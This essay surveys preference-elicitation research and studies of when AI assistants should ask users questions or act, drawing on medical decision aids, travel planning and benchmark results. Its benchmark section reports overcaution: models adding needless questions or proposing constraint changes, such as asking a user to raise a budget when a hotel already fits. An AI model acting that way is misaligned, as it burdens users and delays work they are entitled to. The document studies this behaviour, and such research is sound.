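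The theory behind this view grew out of gambling experiments. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had people choose between two bets and later put a price on each bet separately. Lichtenstein and Slovic also give the decisions of one student, who considered these two bets three times:

| | Chance of winning | Win | Loss | Average result | The student's prices |
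|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 11 in 36 | 1,600 points | 150 points | 385 points | 500, 650, 550 |
| Bet B | 35 in 36 | 400 points | 100 points | 386 points | 400, 400, 400 |

He chose B all three times, but when he had to name a price, he put A higher all three times.

This inconsistency could cost him money. Suppose he owns A and swaps it for B, which he prefers. He then sells B for 400 points and buys A back for 550. He now has his original bet but 150 fewer points, and he could repeat the cycle. Researchers did turn some people who kept to this pattern into "money pumps".

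Most people in the 1971 study showed the same pattern. In the first experiment, 173 students considered six pairs of bets, each with one likely to win a modest sum and one less likely to win a large sum. Of these students, 127 (73%) later asked a higher price for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. Carelessness would also have led students to choose the long shot and ask more for the safer bet, but 83% never did. In another experiment, 14 students played the bets for real money, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before they made a final decision. They still put a higher price on the long shot in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safer bet.

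Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the reversal to how people arrive at each answer. To price a bet, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. Choosing between bets offers no such starting point, so the odds count for more. Later work that Slovic reviews in *The Construction of Preference* supports this explanation. The share of reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were dinners or cinema passes instead of money.

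The economists Grether and Plott designed experiments in 1979 to discredit psychologists' work on preference reversals, but the reversals persisted. Other researchers later eliminated them in markets where people made the same decision repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for being inconsistent. Patients deciding whether to have back surgery usually get no such practice, though commuters choosing a route get some.

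### Whether a true preference lies underneath

People might read their own values with some error, know them directly, or construct them when someone asks. Slovic illustrates these possibilities with a borrowed story about three baseball umpires. One calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the last says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the evidence best fits construction, at least for choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about surgical treatments.

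Preference reversals alone do not prove that people lack real preferences before they are asked. The reversals mostly run in one direction, which would also happen if people had real preferences but reported them with a consistent bias. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman traced nearly two-thirds of reversals to people overpricing the long shot. But "overpricing" here means only that the price was too high to fit the person's choices, which doesn't show that the choices were the true preference.

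The assistant's recommendation depends on which question it asks. If it asks the student to choose, it should recommend B, but if it asks him to put a price on each option, it should recommend A. Repeating either question won't resolve the conflict, because he will give the same answer as before.

The gap can be much wider than in these bets. In a study that Slovic describes, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other groups filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied that they would choose the programme that saved more lives. An assistant that worked out people's priorities from the second kind of question would have advised most people against the programme they chose.

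In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic conclude that designers of such surveys should work as architects rather than archaeologists. If the questions help form the answer, the designer is responsible for making the questions thorough and fair. Slovic describes a similar argument about medical consent by the philosopher MacLean, who holds that doctors already help construct a patient's preferences when they explain the options, so they should do it deliberately and without dominating the patient.

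### How a decision aid works

Doctors already use shared decision-making to help patients work out their values before choosing. It combines the doctor's medical evidence with the patient's goals. *The Doctor Helped Me Decide* (Witkop, Maggio and Konopasky, 2026) describes it as the "co-construction" of a decision.

A patient decision aid prepares the patient for that conversation with a clinician. *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, a 2024 review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, describes aids as leaflets, videos or websites that state the decision and set out the options, including making no change. They then give the benefits and harms of each option and help the patient think about which of these matter most.

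Even setting out the options in one place can help. Maureen Smith, a caregiver quoted by Cochrane, recalls that when her husband had to choose between surgery and radiation for cancer, each specialist focused on their own treatment and nobody compared the two.

Values clarification is the step that deals with what matters most to a person. Suppose Farah has a worn knee and can either have it replaced or manage it with exercise. A decision aid scores each option from 0 to 1 on two attributes.

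| | Pain relief | Independence over the next two months |
|---|---|---|
| Knee replacement | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Exercise | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Farah rates pain relief 9 out of 10 for importance and independence 3. That gives pain relief three-quarters of the weight, so the operation scores 0.73 and exercise 0.63.

The aid then has her picture the first weeks after the operation, including who would help her wash and shop. Farah lives alone and would have to move in with her son. She knew this already, but she had not considered how much she would hate it. She raises independence to 8, and the scores become 0.57 for the operation and 0.74 for exercise.

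An assistant that asked Farah for her ratings at the start would have got a clear answer and recommended the operation. A program that predicted her first answer perfectly would have recommended it too. The strongest argument for the third view is that both methods could work as intended and still give her advice she would reject after ten minutes' thought.

The aid should show Farah the result and ask whether it seems right. If she still wants the operation, she may have given a rating that doesn't reflect her values, or the list may leave out something she cares about, such as being able to kneel in her garden.

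Reflection may only strengthen a decision the person has already half made. Simon (2008) notes that people's preferences change as they decide. *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation* (Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues, 2012) describes earlier experiments by Simon and colleagues in which people came to value the features of the option they chose more highly and those of the rejected option less. If Farah had been leaning towards exercise from the start, she might have raised her rating for independence to justify it. An aid can partly guard against this by making her think about both futures in equal detail, including another year of pain.

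### What the trials found

Cochrane combined 209 trials of decision aids. The trials included 107,698 participants facing 71 different decisions, and compared the aids with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing.

| Outcome | Effect of decision aids | Certainty of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher out of 100 | High |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | High |
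| Choice that matches the person's informed values | 1.75 times as likely | Moderate |
| Indecision about personal values | 7.9 points lower | High |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely | High |
| Regret about the decision | No clear difference (1.2 points lower) | High |

If 40 in 100 patients would make a choice that fits their values without an aid, a factor of 1.75 would raise that to 70. This is the most important result for the third view, but it rests on only 21 of the trials. Aids also combine facts with values clarification. A patient who learns that an operation often fails may make a choice that better fits her values without having thought harder about them, so the comparison with usual care can't show how much the values exercise adds.

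The result for regret is puzzling, because if more people chose what suited them, fewer should have regretted their choice. Perhaps most patients in both groups had little regret, or came to value whatever they chose, as people did in Simon's experiments. The second explanation would also weaken the finding that more people chose what suited them, because if a person's values shifted to fit her choice, it will seem to have suited her whether or not it did when she made it.

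The aids take up little of clinicians' time. Consultations took 1.5 minutes longer when clinicians used an aid during the visit, and there was no clear difference when patients used it beforehand. Patients may spend much longer than that on the aid at home.

### Language models as decision aids

A leaflet has the same questions for everyone, but a language model could follow up on Farah's remark about her son. Cochrane's evidence runs only to March 2022, before people began using chatbots for these decisions, and there is little research on these new tools. The review *Applications, Challenges, and Future Directions of Large Language Models* counts 33 studies of models that give health advice in conversation but only five on shared decision-making.

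Barbaric, Benseler and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis*, built an aid on OpenAI's o3 model for patients with a form of arthritis that begins in childhood. Patients fill in a questionnaire about their preferences, and the aid explains the treatments and makes recommendations they can take to their doctor.

Thirty-four patients gave their views on the aid. Some said the questionnaire made them think about things they had not been considering and would make them more confident about speaking up. They were less sure about the recommendation. Asked whether the aid would help them choose a medicine, 52% answered "Maybe". The patients seem to have valued the help with thinking more than the advice, as the third view would predict. But the study had no control group and did not measure whether anyone made a better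 decision.

Three specialists also rated the aid's output for ten past cases. Of their ratings, 97% were acceptable for acknowledging the patient's preferences, but only 70% for the choice of treatment and 60% for factual accuracy. A patient who reflects carefully on wrong facts can still make a bad decision. The specialists recommended the same treatment in at most one case in ten, so some low ratings may reflect disagreement among doctors.

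A model can also acknowledge a preference without giving it much weight. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, gave four models two medical cases and added statements such as a patient's preference for quality of life over length of life. The models acknowledged the preference in all 96 trials with such a statement, but on average the aggressiveness of their recommended treatment changed by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale. One model's recommendations shifted in the direction the statement implied only 62.5% of the time.

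A small change in advice is not always a mistake, because a good adviser will keep recommending a treatment that the facts strongly favour, whatever the patient values. Basu had no panel of doctors to judge how far the advice should have moved, and the models rated the aggressiveness of their own advice. The differences between the models before any patient had spoken are more worrying for the third view. GPT-5.2's ratings averaged 3.5 and those of two other models averaged 2.0, so patients who are still forming their preferences could start from quite different advice depending on which assistant they use.

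Basu also found that making GPT-5.2 list the patient's values before recommending a treatment slightly reduced the effect of those values. Making it score each treatment against them helped a little, but none of the changes was statistically significant. So an assistant repeating a patient's values back to her doesn't show that it used them. She could check by asking what it would have recommended if she had said the opposite.

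### "What matters most to you?"

The physicians James Weinstein and Ogan Gurel argue in the Los Angeles Times (July 2026) that AI cannot address the central question in these decisions, "What matters most to you?" They write that the medical difference between treatments is small for many common conditions, so success depends on whether the choice fits the patient. AI can estimate what usually works for similar people, but it lacks information about what a particular patient wants to protect or avoid.

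One example is a retired teacher whose symptom checker had found an abnormal heart rhythm and favoured an invasive procedure. She arrived frightened and convinced that she had only one option. In conversation, it became clear that she most wanted to avoid a long recovery and stay well enough to visit her grandchildren, so medication and monitoring suited her better.

The symptom checker failed to find out what she wanted, but that doesn't show that an AI assistant couldn't have. The doctors didn't know either until they talked to her. An assistant can ask the same question, as the arthritis aid does, and some patients may answer a program more freely than a doctor they are afraid of offending.

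An assistant can also predict, to some extent, what a person values. Software that had read the teacher's messages might well have guessed that her grandchildren mattered most to her. In several studies, the medical predictors tested so far were right about 70% of the time. That is accurate enough to help when a patient can't speak, but it doesn't justify skipping the question when the patient can answer.

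Weinstein and Gurel's claim is strongest if it means that AI has no authority to answer for a patient. Even if a program correctly predicts that the teacher will refuse the procedure, she has not yet refused it. She may change her mind tomorrow, and she is the one who will live with the result. If her preference is still forming, there may not yet be a fact for the prediction to match. Hearing the prediction could also influence her decision. But none of this is specific to AI, since her doctor has no authority to answer for her either.

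They suggest that patients ask whom an option is best for, what the system does not know about them, and what would happen if they waited or chose differently. These are sensible questions to ask any adviser. Weinstein also leads a health group at Microsoft, which develops AI, so he is unlikely to oppose the technology.

### Travellers who find out what they want while planning

Travellers, too, often discover what they want only after seeing some options. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, interviewed eight frequent travellers and nine professional travel agents. The travellers described recent trips, then thought aloud while using two AI tools, Google's Gemini and Tripadvisor's trip planner, for about half an hour each. The agents explained how they work with clients.

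From the interviews, Sun and colleagues identified 11 things people do with preferences and constraints while planning. These include discovering them from examples, refining vague ones, spotting conflicts between them and leaving some decisions open until the trip.

One traveller planning a trip to Japan saw a picture of red maple leaves and began looking for places where she could still see autumn colours. Another moved her dates to catch the whale-watching season. A parent wanted restaurants suitable for children, then ruled one out after a reviewer called it the noisiest they had ever visited. A man who chose "nature" on Tripadvisor got beaches, which he did not count as nature.

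Not all of these people formed a new preference. The parent already wanted somewhere that wouldn't scare her child, and learned only that the restaurant was noisy. A well-informed assistant could have excluded it without helping her work out what she wanted. The man with the beaches knew what he meant by nature, and the tool misinterpreted it. The maple leaves are the best example of a new preference, though she may always have liked autumn colours without connecting them with this trip. The interviews show that asking for everything at the start works badly, but they are weaker evidence that people lack underlying values.

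The travel agents dealt with this in several ways. One asks new clients about their most memorable trip. When a client described a meal in Paris, she concluded that food mattered to them. Another agent asks clients who mention hiking whether they mean a paved path or a dirt trail in the mountains. The agents also challenge unrealistic plans, such as a four-day trip to the Maldives for someone who would spend much of that time flying.

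The AI tools tended to produce an itinerary straight away. One traveller who had mentioned a general interest in museums got four museum visits in three days. Another asked whether she would have to start again if she thought of something else halfway through.

Sun and colleagues recommend that an assistant keep a visible list of the traveller's preferences, which the traveller can edit at any time and mark as strict or negotiable. The assistant should also show how each change affects the plan and pick up new preferences while the traveller is browsing. These suggestions are reasonable, but the study didn't test them. The travellers in the study were aged 21 to 38 and came from the researchers' own networks. They tried the tools in summer 2024, so current assistants may ask more questions than those tools did.

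Earlier research gives some experimental support for showing people examples. Pu and Chen (2008), in *User-Involved Preference Elicitation for Product Search and Recommender Systems*, point out that a traveller may not think to mention where she is willing to change planes until she sees a flight with a connection somewhere she dislikes. They report that, in one set of studies, every user revised at least one preference while searching.

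One recommendation is to include some options that don't best fit the preferences a user has stated, but would if the user added one more. Suppose a traveller has asked only for a low fare. Along with the cheapest flight, the assistant could show one that costs 20 euros more and has a much longer connection. If she prefers it, the assistant has learned that she worries about missing flights, which she had not thought to mention. In an experiment with 40 volunteers, those who saw such suggestions stated more preferences and made more accurate choices than those who did not.

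The same approach would help with delays. Before asking how bad a missed connection would be, an assistant could explain that the traveller would spend a night near the airport, take a new flight at seven, and arrive an hour after the wedding starts. A traveller who has pictured this can give a better answer than one who has been told only that the risk is 12%.

### The reply from those who would ask or predict

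Supporters of asking can point out that many preferences are settled enough to use. The student who reversed his preference between the bets still chose B every time. A traveller has to choose a flight, not price one, so an assistant can ask her to choose between two realistic itineraries and rely on the answer. Someone who has flown the same route every month for years has also had the repetition and feedback that made reversals disappear in the markets. This reply is weaker for Farah, who would have chosen the operation at first and exercise ten minutes later.

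An unsettled preference also matters only if it could change the decision. Surgery was right for Clara unless living with her knee pain had a utility above 0.9, so the advice stays the same if her estimate varies between 0.7 and 0.85 as she thinks about it. Farah needed to reflect because she was wavering between ratings that led to different treatments.

Reflection also takes time. In the earlier choice between a short and a long layover, with a 12% risk on the short one, the long one is better if a missed connection is as bad as more than 18.2 hours of waiting. Suppose a traveller thinks it equally likely that missing the connection would be as bad as 15 hours of waiting or 22. If the assistant books the long layover right away, she loses the equivalent of 21 minutes of waiting if the true figure is 15 and nothing if it is 22. The average loss is about ten minutes, so half an hour of guided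 reflection would take more time than it could save on average.

People seem to judge reasonably well when working out their values is worth the effort. In studies by Pommeranz and colleagues, users were willing to make more effort when it let them express more of what they wanted, but not when it seemed unnecessary. An assistant could therefore offer a quick recommendation for a routine flight, and a longer conversation to anyone who wants one. For an operation that a patient can't undo, it should probably suggest the longer conversation without waiting to be asked.

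Supporters of prediction reply that some patients cannot reflect at all. An unconscious man can't work out whether he would accept long-term dialysis. But if he never thought about it while he was well, he may never have had an answer for his wife or even the best possible predictor to identify. He would have needed help forming one years earlier, perhaps from a planning tool like ACPAgent.

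## When an assistant should ask and when it knows enough to act

An assistant never knows everything a person wants, so missing information alone isn't enough reason to keep asking. Before it stops asking and makes a recommendation, the assistant has to work out whether the missing information could change the choice.

### The shared-action test

Suppose Greta asks an assistant to book a hotel for a conference. Her employer pays up to 150 euros a night, and she doesn't mind what the room costs within that limit. She wants a short walk to the venue and a quiet room, but hasn't said which matters more.

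| Hotel | Walk | Room | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcade | 5 minutes | Quiet | 140 euros |
| Bellevue | 5 minutes | Noisy | 125 euros |
| Crown | 25 minutes | Quiet | 110 euros |

The Arcade and the Bellevue are equally close, but the Arcade is quieter. The Crown is as quiet as the Arcade but farther away. The Arcade is the best choice whether the walk or quiet matters more, so the assistant should book it without asking.

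Now suppose the Arcade is full. Greta should stay at the Bellevue if she cares more about the walk and at the Crown if she cares more about quiet. No hotel is right in both cases, so the assistant should ask her.

Finally, suppose her employer pays only 100 euros. None of the hotels is within the limit, so asking Greta about noise won't help. The assistant should suggest raising the limit by 10 euros, which would make the Crown available.

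Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, turn this reasoning into a formal test. For each preference p that the person might still have, let A(p) be the set of options that are acceptable to someone with that preference. The assistant should:

- act if at least one option is in A(p) for every possible p;
- ask if every A(p) contains an option, but no option is in all of them;
- propose the cheapest permitted change to the constraints if no option meets them.

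Whether an assistant should ask or act can change even if it learns nothing new about the person. In the earlier choice between two layovers, the storm lowered the threshold for booking the longer one from 18.2 to 8.3 hours of waiting. If the assistant knows only that a traveller considers a missed connection as bad as 5 to 15 hours of waiting, it can book the short layover before the storm appears, but afterwards it has to ask him because 8.3 falls within that range.

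Whether an assistant should ask depends partly on which options count as acceptable. In most of their tasks, Li and colleagues accept only the best option or one that ties with it. By that standard, the assistant has to ask Clara about her knee, because her answer could change the advice. But surgery is never more than 0.1 worse for her than her best option, so an assistant that accepts any option within that margin can recommend the operation without asking.

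The test also doesn't account for how likely each preference is. If one guest in 10,000 would prefer the Crown to the Arcade, an assistant that applied the test strictly would have to question all 10,000. An assistant can avoid this by comparing a question's value of information with the trouble of answering it.

### Models that ask when they could act

Li and colleagues used the test to build 4,320 tasks. Each requires a language model to divide objects among people, schedule a meeting, choose an apartment for a group, or match the members of two groups by how they rank each other. None involves medicine or travel. Exact solvers, programs that check every possibility, calculated the right decision for each task.

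The model should act in half of the tasks. The other half are divided equally among asking about a preference, asking what rule the group uses to combine its members' preferences, and proposing a change to a constraint. Both tasks in a pair have the same kind of difficulty, but only one requires the model to address it.

In one pair of cases, four flatmates have ranked four apartments and want the one whose worst ranking is best. Apartment 1 wins because nobody ranks it below third, while each of the others is somebody's last choice. Suppose the model hasn't been told whether the first flatmate prefers apartment 1 or apartment 3. Apartment 1 wins either way, because apartment 3 is another flatmate's last choice. But if the model hasn't been told whether she prefers apartment 1 or apartment 2, it has to ask, because whichever she likes less is her last choice and the other one wins.

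The researchers tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, along with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 92.57% | 87.25% | 91.50% |
| Errors in the 2,160 tasks where the model should act | 303 | 468 | 244 |
| Errors in the 2,160 tasks where it should ask or propose a change | 18 | 83 | 123 |

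GPT-6 Astra made 303 of its 321 errors in cases where it should have just acted, and Claude Sonnet 5 made 468 of its 551 errors in such cases. Both models were very good at detecting that something was missing or impossible, but much worse at detecting when the problem made no difference.

Most of GPT-6 Astra's 303 unnecessary interventions had little to do with personal preferences. Judging by the scores for each kind of task, only 49 came in tasks where a preference was missing, while 123 came where the group's rule was uncertain and 131 where the constraints could be met. The last kind of error matters most for an assistant that serves one person, since it would include telling Greta to find more money when a hotel already fits her budget.

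A second set of tasks gave a less reassuring result than the 49 errors. The researchers matched the two halves of each pair more closely, so that the same comparison was missing from the same person's ranking in both. GPT-6 Astra made both decisions correctly in only 44% of the preference pairs.

### Why the required answer changed the decision

Li and colleagues also gave the models 2,160 of the original tasks with three versions of the instructions. The second version spelled out what a response must contain. For example, a question had to name the options to compare, and a proposed change had to come with an option it would make possible. The third version also required evidence, such as the best option under each possible preference.

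| Correct decisions | Original instructions | Contents spelled out | Contents and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.59% | 94.58% | 97.59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.74% | 90.56% | 94.21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.08% | 95.79% | 96.99% |

The facts of each task stayed the same, so the instructions must have changed how the models reached their decisions. Filling in the required parts probably makes a model do some of the reasoning it would otherwise skip. A model that has to name the two hotels Greta must choose between may find that there is no such pair. If it has to write down her best hotel under each preference, it will write "Arcade" twice, which completes the shared-action test.

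In the more closely matched tasks, spelling out the contents raised the share of preference pairs that GPT-6 Astra got entirely right from 44% to 98%, so its score under the original instructions understates how well it can judge. Once the contents were spelled out, adding a general reminder that the model could intervene brought only small improvements.

A developer could use this result by having an assistant list the best option under each possible preference before it asks anything. This is easy in the benchmark because each preference task leaves out one comparison, leaving only two possibilities to check. A traveller who has said nothing about price, noise, distance or breakfast could have too many possible preferences to list, so the assistant would have to focus on those most likely to change the booking.

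GPT-6 Astra could also use the answers it received. In a separate test, it completed 99% of 540 tasks that required a question or a changed constraint. In each task, it had to respond, then make a final choice after receiving feedback.

### Models that ask too little or ask badly

Other researchers have found almost the opposite problem. In *UserBench*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models plan trips for a simulated traveller who at first gives only basic facts, such as the dates and the need for a hotel. The traveller hints at a preference, rather than stating it, when the model asks about the right subject or after several turns without progress. For example, a traveller who wants a direct flight might say that she has a packed schedule and wants to spend little time in transit.

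The model has up to 20 turns to talk to the simulated traveller and search for options before it picks one for each part of the trip. Claude Sonnet 4 uncovered the most, 34% of preferences. It learned 26% by asking questions, and the traveller volunteered the other 8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro uncovered 30% of preferences, including 24% by asking questions.

An assistant doesn't need to uncover every preference, since some would not change the booking. But the assistants tested also chose poorly. On a scale where 1 means choosing the best option for every part of the trip, GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.33. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.31 despite learning more about the traveller, so asking was not its only weakness.

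When Qian and colleagues let models submit several options and counted only the best, GPT-4o's score rose to 0.71, while the share of preferences it uncovered fell from 27% to 15%. It scored higher because it covered more possibilities, even though it learned less about what the traveller wanted. The researchers often saw models guess early and rarely saw them ask for too much. Allowing more turns did not reliably help, because longer conversations often became repetitive or went off topic.

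An assistant can also ask questions and still give a worse answer. In Li, Bose and colleagues' *PrefDisco* (2025), 21 models answered questions from ten existing tests in subjects including mathematics, science and medicine. Each simulated user had hidden preferences about the explanation, such as plain language or reassurance. The researchers compared three kinds of answer: a generic one, one the model gave after asking up to five questions, and one it gave after seeing all the preferences.

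In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and test (29%), the answer a model gave after questioning the user suited them less well than the generic one. The models asked only about 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to do better. But forcing every model to ask more improved the fit on social reasoning and worsened it on mathematics and science.

On the medical exam questions, 16 of the 21 models improved by asking. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 36% of the improvement possible when it knew all the preferences, followed by Claude Opus 4 with 33%. When GPT-4.1 asked, its answers fit the preferences less well.

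Personalising also made the answers less accurate. Across all ten tests, accuracy was 65.2% for generic answers, 61.8% when the models knew the preferences from the start and 60.1% when they had to ask. Most of the loss therefore came from adapting the answer rather than from asking questions. The loss is serious for a medical assistant, because a reassuring explanation of the wrong diagnosis doesn't help the patient. However, PrefDisco covers only how people want information presented. An assistant can't infer from a patient's wish for plain language whether she would accept the risks of surgery.

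*Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes TravelBench, a benchmark that uses real requests to Amap, Alibaba's map service. It has 500 requests that a model should handle alone, 500 that call for a conversation, and 100 that the model can't fulfil with the tools and information available. A simulated user answers the model's questions using a profile based partly on real people's anonymised preferences, and another language model grades the result.

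A model can plan well with a user and still try to carry out a request it should turn down. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 83 out of 100 on the conversations, ahead of GPT-5.1 with 71, but it recognised only 51% of the impossible requests, while GPT-5.1 recognised 80%. One version of Kimi K2 recognised 94% but scored only 50 on the conversations.

TravelBench doesn't measure what share of preferences a model uncovers or how much personalising improves a plan. Its conversation score combines the quality of the questions with planning, use of information and presentation. The way the researchers sorted the requests is also a problem. They ran GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash three times each on every request, and labelled the request as needing a conversation if the models asked something in all six runs. If those models tend to ask unnecessary questions, as Li, Lin and colleagues found with other models,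 some of these requests may not need a conversation.

Developers can try to improve a model's questions without retraining it. In Wang and Jiang's *PRIME* (2026), a program collects written lessons from earlier conversations and gives the model those that fit the current one. One lesson is to combine related questions, such as the venue and the number of guests, and another is to ask something before writing a full itinerary. Wang and Jiang report that this method is competitive with training by trial and error on eight kinds of interactive task, including trip planning. But the lessons come largely from tasks in which the user is hiding something important. An assistant that applied them everywhere might ask Greta unnecessary questions when the Arcade is free.

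### Why people leave preferences unstated

In these benchmarks, the researchers decide what the user holds back. Real users often leave things out because stating them takes time. *When to Ask a Question*, by Park, Donahue and Raghavan, models a rational user who mentions a preference only if getting it right is worth the effort of stating it. The assistant fills in the rest from what it knows about people in general. The user may not get exactly what they want, but they get something good enough with much less work.

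The assistant's defaults suit some people far better than others. Suppose a city trip has ten details, such as the hotel and the restaurants, and each can be cheap or expensive. Nine in ten visitors generally prefer expensive options and the rest generally prefer cheap ones, but everyone departs from their usual preference on one detail in ten, on average. As in Park and colleagues' basic model, a trip's score starts at ten points and drops by one for each wrong detail and each question.

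| Average points | Visitors who prefer expensive options | Visitors who prefer cheap options | All visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions, everything expensive | 9.00 | 1.00 | 8.20 |
| One question, other details follow the answer | 7.38 | 7.38 | 7.38 |

An assistant that maximises the average should therefore ask nothing. It then gets about nine of the ten details wrong for visitors on a budget, even though one question would have made their trip as good as everyone else's. The assistant may already take into account that such visitors exist, but there are too few of them to justify questioning the other 90%.

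Park and colleagues also used data from 5,000 people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi. The assistant had to guess each person's two favorites, and each question lowered its score by 0.3 times as much as a wrong guess did. Asking four questions gave the highest average score. When the researchers gave much more weight to the people with the worst results, the best number of questions rose to nine and then to all ten.

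More concern for the worst-off doesn't always justify more questions. In the theoretical model, where asking a question loses as many points as getting a detail wrong, the best number of questions can rise at first as that concern grows, but it eventually falls to zero. Each question loses about as many points as its answer gains, so asking everyone about everything would leave each person with no points.

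The model assumes that the assistant knows exactly how common each preference is, that every user finds questions equally tiresome, and that users who don't mention something probably don't mind much about it. But people may leave out something important because they don't yet know it is relevant, like the traveller who mentions connections only after seeing one she dislikes. An assistant should be slower to rely on defaults when the person is new to the decision.

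### Preferences that are unknown and preferences that vary

An assistant that predicts a person is equally likely to choose either of two options may have no information about them, or plenty of evidence that they choose each half the time. An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, propose that assistants estimate which is true. Their proposal is mainly for home assistants that act without being asked, and they haven't tested it.

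Suppose Hugo has booked 20 trips and taken the early flight on 10 of them, while Ines has never booked before. A simple way to estimate the chance that someone will choose the early flight is to add one to the number of early flights and divide by the number of trips plus two. This gives 11/22 for Hugo and 1/2 for Ines, both 50%. If each then takes an early flight, the estimate rises to 67% for Ines but only 52% for Hugo. The assistant therefore learns much more from another booking by Ines than from another by Hugo.

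An and colleagues would also have the assistant track whether an estimate comes from the person's own history or from other people's. If the estimate is based on other people, the assistant might ask Ines whether she usually likes to leave early. If it knows her usual preference but not her present situation, it should ask about this trip. It could also wait if better information is about to arrive. When the assistant has plenty of evidence and someone's choices still vary, An and colleagues suggest that it stop looking for a single preference and choose whatever is easiest to reverse, or ask only if the consequences are substantial.

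This would spare people many pointless questions, but the assistant could easily mistake missing context for a changeable preference. Hugo may always fly early for work and late on holiday, in which case the assistant could predict his choices perfectly if it knew the purpose of each trip. Even if his taste does vary, he may know exactly what he wants today. The assistant should stop asking him which flight he usually prefers, but it can still ask which he wants this time.

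An assistant should take even more care when a patient's answers change. If she prefers surgery on Monday and exercise on Tuesday, she may still be working out what she values, as Farah was with her knee, so the assistant shouldn't conclude that either treatment would be acceptable to her.

### How many questions are enough

The evidence that models ask too much comes from very different tasks than the evidence that they ask too little. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, the model sees nearly all the relevant facts, and only a third of the tasks call for a question. In UserBench, the traveller's preferences are hidden at the start, so a model that books immediately can only guess. Always asking first would make sense in UserBench but would fail two-thirds of the tasks in the other test.

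The studies also tested different models. The newest ones in UserBench and PrefDisco date from 2025, while Li, Lin and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra. Newer models may have learned to ask more, or the same model may ask too much on one kind of task and too little on the other. Both mistakes could come from failing to work out which missing facts would change the choice.

Even a model without this weakness would have no fixed number of questions to aim for. In the city trip example, the best number depends on how much trouble a question causes compared with a wrong detail.

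| Cost of a question compared with a wrong detail | Number of questions with the highest average score |
|---|---|
| The same | 0 |
| One-fifth | 2 |
| One-twentieth | 10 |

At one-fifth, asking a single question is slightly worse than asking none, because after one answer of "cheap" the visitor is still equally likely to belong to either group. A second "cheap" makes it 90% likely that the visitor prefers cheap options, so the two questions together are worth asking. At one-twentieth, the assistant should ask about every detail, because even its best guess has a 10% chance of being wrong.

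A traveller may find a question about restaurants more trouble than a disappointing dinner, but a few minutes of questions before an operation that can't be undone are a small burden compared with a wrong choice. The prenatal-testing program can adjust to the stakes because it asks more questions when its designers set a stricter limit on the expected loss.

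## How far people's answers can be trusted

The prenatal program needed few questions partly because its answers came from stored utilities, which don't change with the wording of a question. A real person's answer can depend on how an assistant asks, and the assistant can make the problem worse by agreeing too readily with the first thing the person says.

### Three measurements of one illness

Suppose Jonas (fictitious, like Karin below) has a chronic illness. An operation would restore him to full health, but 8% of patients die from it. On a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health), the operation has an expected utility of 0.92, so he should have it if living with the illness has a utility below 0.92.

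An interviewer could measure this utility in three ways. In a standard gamble, Jonas accepts a risk of death of up to 5% in exchange for a cure, which gives 0.95. In a time trade-off, he says that eight and a half healthy years would be as good as ten years with the illness, which gives 0.85. On a rating scale, he puts a cross 65% of the way along a line from the worst imaginable health to perfect health, which gives 0.65. By the first answer he should refuse the operation, and by the other two he should have it.

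Real results commonly fall in this order. Jonas's answers may still be consistent, because the methods involve different sacrifices. In the gamble he risks his life now, in the time trade-off he gives up years that may seem far off, and on the rating scale he gives up nothing. *Transhiatal vs extended transthoracic resection in oesophageal carcinoma*, a study of cancer patients' preferences, calls the standard gamble the gold standard and notes that researchers often don't accept rating-scale scores as true utilities, because the rating scale involves no risk.

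Jonas faces a real risk of death, so the gamble is the closest of the three to his decision, and an assistant should give it the most weight. But cumulative prospect theory describes biases about losses and small probabilities that would make Jonas refuse risks he might otherwise accept, so 0.95 may be too high.

*QALYs without bias?* tries to correct for this (QALYs are years of life weighted by utilities like these). The researchers used four stages of questions to measure how each person weighs gains, losses and probabilities, then adjusted the person's answers accordingly. Few patients would sit through that before an operation. It is also debatable whether an assistant should correct Jonas's answers, because if he dreads dying on the operating table more than the odds seem to justify, that dread may be part of what he cares about.

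### The order of the questions

To find the 5% in Jonas's standard gamble, the interviewer has to try several risks, but their order can vary. In titration, the interviewer starts at one end and changes the risk one step at a time until Jonas changes his answer. The ping-pong method alternates between high and low risks, gradually narrowing the range. If Jonas had a fixed utility and reported it accurately, both methods would produce the same number.

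Lenert, Cher and colleagues (1998), in *The Effect of Search Procedures on Utility Elicitations*, tested this by randomly assigning healthy volunteers to one of two computer programs that differed only in the order of the questions. The volunteers imagined living with severe anaemia, chronic bone pain or other effects of Gaucher's disease, an inherited disorder. Average utilities were 0.10 to 0.15 higher with titration, in both the standard gamble and the time trade-off. When the scaling method differed as well, the gap for the same state of health reached 0.28.

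The volunteers repeated the test in the second and third weeks, but the gap remained and their answers did not converge. Lenert and colleagues conclude that the questions heavily influence people's utilities and may create them, which fits the view that people construct their preferences when asked.

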